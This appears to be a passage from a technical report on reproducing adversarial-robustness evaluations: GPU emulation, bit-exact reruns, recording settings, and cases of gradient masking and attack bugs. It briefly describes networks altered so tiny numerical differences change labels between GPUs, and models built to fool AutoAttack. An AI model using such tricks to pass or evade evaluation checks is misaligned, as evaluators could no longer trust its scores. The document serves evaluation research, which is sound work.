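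Srivastava and colleagues used this method to exactly reproduce the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and GPT-2, a small language model, on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The method slows the arithmetic and needs storage for the rounding decisions, which the first evaluator has to record during the original run. It is promising for robustness work because training, like gradient attacks on image classifiers, uses convolutions and backward passes, but they did not try it on an attack.

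### Emulating a GPU on an ordinary processor

Badash and colleagues fed tensor cores specially chosen numbers to work out how they add. In FP16, an Ampere GPU adds eight products to the running total and then the next eight, while a Hopper GPU adds all sixteen at once. In each step, the hardware aligns the terms with the largest one and cuts off the bits that no longer fit.

Suppose the first two products are 2²⁰ and −2²⁰, the ninth is 2⁻¹⁰ and the rest are zero. On Ampere, the large products cancel in the first step, before the small one is added, so the result is 2⁻¹⁰. On Hopper, the small product is added in the same step as the large ones, which cuts off its bits, so the result is 0.

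The CPU program reproduced the GPU results bit for bit on 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices. The only hardware detail it needs is which GPU produced the results. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices with the program took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro. It does not cover convolutions, attention or complete models.

Cankaya built an emulator for a language model with 4 billion parameters. It uses a 4-gigabyte table of the GPU's result for every possible FP32 input to the exponential function, and a catalogue of the kernels NVIDIA's library uses for each matrix shape. The emulator matched the feed-forward layers on four GPU models, and on an A100 it also matched an attention layer and a complete forward pass. On an H100, 37.9% of the values in one layer differed for an input of 100 tokens, because the library used a proprietary kernel that the emulator does not reproduce. The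 difference disappeared for inputs of 250 tokens or more. The emulator covers only NVIDIA GPUs and forward passes.

Neither program can therefore rerun a gradient attack on an image classifier, and emulation would probably be too slow anyway, judging by the run times. The program by Badash and colleagues takes 50 seconds per large matrix product, or about 2.7 billion operations per second. If an image classifier needed 10 billion operations per forward pass, replaying 10,000 saved images would take about ten hours. Rerunning PGD on the same images with 100 steps, each requiring as much computation as three forward passes, would take about four months.

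Cankaya proposes recomputing a random sample of the results, which takes less compute than recomputing all of them. If someone had altered the results for 1% of the images, recomputing 300 randomly chosen images would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one alteration.

### What a robustness evaluation has to fix

Most of these methods were developed for language models that only answer prompts. A robustness evaluation also includes an attack and a scoring rule, so evaluators have to record more.

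| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | The exact file, in the number format used for the test |
| Inputs | Which images or requests, in which order |
| Preprocessing | Resizing, normalisation and rounding of images; chat template and system prompt for language models |
| Attack code | The exact version and every parameter, with the budget at full precision |
| Seeds | Those of the attack, of any random component in the model and of token sampling |
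| Batch composition | The size of every batch and, for text, the length of every sequence |
| Libraries | Framework, CUDA and driver versions, choice of attention kernel, TF32 and algorithm-selection settings |
| Hardware | The exact GPU product, the number of GPUs and how they share the model |
| Scoring rule | The tie rule, the check on the budget and, for language models, the judge with its own settings |

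How several GPUs share a model can affect the bits. Cankaya found no change between running a model on one A100 and running it on two or four, with different layers on each GPU. Splitting a single layer among GPUs also splits its sums, so evaluators have to record how many GPUs share each layer. Anyone who tests a model through a cloud service controls only some of the settings in the table, since the provider chooses the hardware, libraries and batches.

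Evaluators should also publish more than the final score, because two different runs can have the same score. If the runs disagree on 16 images and each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, the scores match about 20% of the time. Comparing a hash of the final logits for every image is a much stricter test, and it also detects nearly all changes earlier in the computation, because they nearly always alter the final logits.

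### What a match proves

If a second evaluator runs the recorded program and gets the same hashes, then that program produced the published number on these inputs and in this environment. Nobody changed the results afterwards, and no library update has altered them. The rerun would not detect an update that leaves every bit unchanged, but such an update would not affect the score.

Exact repeatability also makes experiments easier to interpret. Suppose an evaluator changes the attack's step size and robust accuracy falls by three images. If the program is bit-exact from run to run, the new step size caused the drop, rather than random numerical noise. Three images may still be too few to conclude that the new step size is better in general.

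A mismatch is harder to interpret because differing hashes do not show how far apart the outputs are. When Alves and colleagues compared an A100 with an H100, none of the hashes matched, although the logits differed by only about 10⁻⁷. Under the margins assumed earlier for a 10,000-image benchmark, a difference that small would change at most 0.0004 labels. If evaluators publish the logits along with the hashes, others can check whether a mismatch matters.

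### Scores that are reproducible but wrong

A bit-exact rerun repeats the original attack, so it provides no evidence that the attack was strong. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built models that look robust under AutoAttack but are not. They placed a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier and trained only the denoising network, at a very low learning rate for at most one pass through the data. The method worked every time on three datasets and several types of network.

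With this front end, an ordinary ResNet-18 correctly classified 91% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 88% after PGD with 50 steps and five restarts. When the attack ignored the front end while computing gradients, accuracy fell to 0%. Boytsov and colleagues attribute the false robustness to gradient masking and report finding no numerical anomalies. The case therefore differs from loss saturation, which a wider number format or a different loss can reduce.

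AutoAttack does expose this single model, because it includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients and reduced the model's accuracy to 1%. To defeat Square Attack as well, the researchers combined three such models and used a randomly chosen one for each query. With classifiers that had also received some adversarial training, this ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on 500 CIFAR-10 images, but only 18.2% on adversarial images made without the front end. The paper gives 99% confidence intervals of ±2.5 and ±3.6 points. For 500 images, intervals of that size are closer to 95%, but this doesn't affect the conclusion because the two accuracies differ by more than 70 points.

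RobustBench does not accept models with random components, but anyone can run AutoAttack on such a model. AutoAttack then displays a warning that Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss. With fixed seeds and a recorded environment, every rerun would give the same score of 90.8%.

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, a perturbation budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the picture with any other picture, so no classifier can be robust. The accuracy of the models with a front end stayed above zero even at that budget, so the attack was failing to find adversarial images that must exist.

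Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, examined a published defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. They trained new models with the developers' public code, ran the same AutoAttack evaluation, and obtained robust accuracies consistent with those in the developers' repository. Retraining makes this stronger confirmation than a bit-exact rerun, but the scores were still far too high. The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, at a budget of 8/255 as they improved the attack.

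| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Adversarial images made on a simplified model | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The defence normalises its layers' predictions and then takes the third-highest score for each class, which masks the gradients. Zhang and colleagues replaced this rule with a simple average, attacked the simplified model and tested the resulting images on the original one. On CIFAR-10, this change strengthened the attack more than any other. On CIFAR-100, it lowered robust accuracy by 12.4 points, slightly less than the 13.3-point reduction from switching from AutoAttack to PGD with 500 steps. The tests used only 100 images per dataset,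 so the sampling error at a robust accuracy of 11% is about 3 percentage points, which is small compared with a drop of 51 points.

They also applied an existing test of attack strength. It retrains the network's last layer so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and then runs the attack to see whether it finds one. The original evaluation code passed this test only 60% of the time.

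Mistakes can also make a score too low. In an earlier version of the study, each stage of a multi-stage attack measured the perturbation budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. After k stages, a pixel could have changed by up to k × 8/255, and some perturbations were ten times larger than allowed. A bit-exact rerun would have reproduced the same wrong score. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug.

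### Other environments, test samples and seeds

A bit-exact run fixes one order of operations, which may happen to give a favourable result. In the Feynman experiment, 8 of 1,000 answers diverged from the rest at the 103rd token. With batch-invariant kernels, the answer is always the same, so the user no longer sees that another was almost as likely. If the two continuations were a refusal and a harmful answer, the deterministic run would produce only one of them.

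An evaluator could also try several environments and publish the best result, which anyone with the same set-up could reproduce exactly. Across Yuan and colleagues' 12 set-ups, the accuracy of one reasoning model in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of 1.04 percentage points on MATH500 and 9.15 on AIME'24. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, or about 1.7 points on MATH500 and 15 on AIME'24.

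For image classifiers in FP32, a lucky order matters much less, since it should rarely change more than a few labels in 10,000. The sampling error, about 0.5 points for 10,000 images, matters more, and a bit-exact rerun does not reduce it. Fixing the attack's seed hides the variation between seeds, which is tiny for most deterministic classifiers but can be large for defences with random components.

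### Alternatives to exact agreement

Evaluators who accept small differences can compare logits within a tolerance d to check whether two environments compute nearly the same function. If the logits agree within d, the earlier 2d argument limits how much a replayed score can change.

A tolerance wide enough for different GPUs can also hide other changes. Cankaya measured how much the outputs differed between an A100 and an H100 with the same settings, then with one setting also different between them. A different format for the quantised weights made the difference about 27 times larger, and a different attention implementation made it about 10 times larger. A different batch size left it almost unchanged. A tolerance check between these GPUs would therefore catch the wrong weight format but not the wrong batch size.

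Badash and colleagues object that tolerance checks have no formal guarantee against someone who deliberately exploits small differences. Möller and colleagues show that this concern is real, having altered networks so that tiny numerical differences gave a chosen image different labels on two GPUs.

To check whether a model stays robust wherever it may run, a developer can count an image as robust only if it survives the attack in every environment tested. Adding environments can only lower this score or leave it unchanged, so evaluators have to list the ones they used. Each added environment also gives the attack another attempt. If 100 images each have a 50% chance of breaking in any one run, about 50 survive one run and about 3 survive five, even if all five use the same GPU. A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of reruns in a single environment. Even a long list of environments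 does not cover every possible order of addition, and a search that learns the worst order may find one that no GPU would use.

The spread over several reruns is more useful to someone who plans to repeat the evaluation, because it shows how close the new score is likely to be. Zhang and colleagues ran each attack ten times and found a standard deviation of 2.3 points for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, where the defence's own randomness affects every run. The spread covers only what changed between the runs. If the evaluators changed the seed but always used the same GPU, it doesn't show how scores would vary on other GPUs. It also differs from the confidence intervals that Boytsov and colleagues report, which describe the uncertainty from testing only 500 images.

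Published adversarial inputs let others check whether the attack's reported successes are real. After Fort found the bug in their attack, Zhang and colleagues split the work into two programs. The first runs the attack and saves the final images. The second loads them with the original data and tests them on the original defence. Because the second program shares no code with the attack, it can detect a perturbation that exceeds the budget. It needs one forward pass per image, or several if the model has random components, and works on any hardware that can run the model.

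A replay cannot show that the remaining images are robust, since a stronger attack may still break them. But other researchers can add their own adversarial inputs to the published set, and each one that breaks a remaining image and passes the same check lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy.
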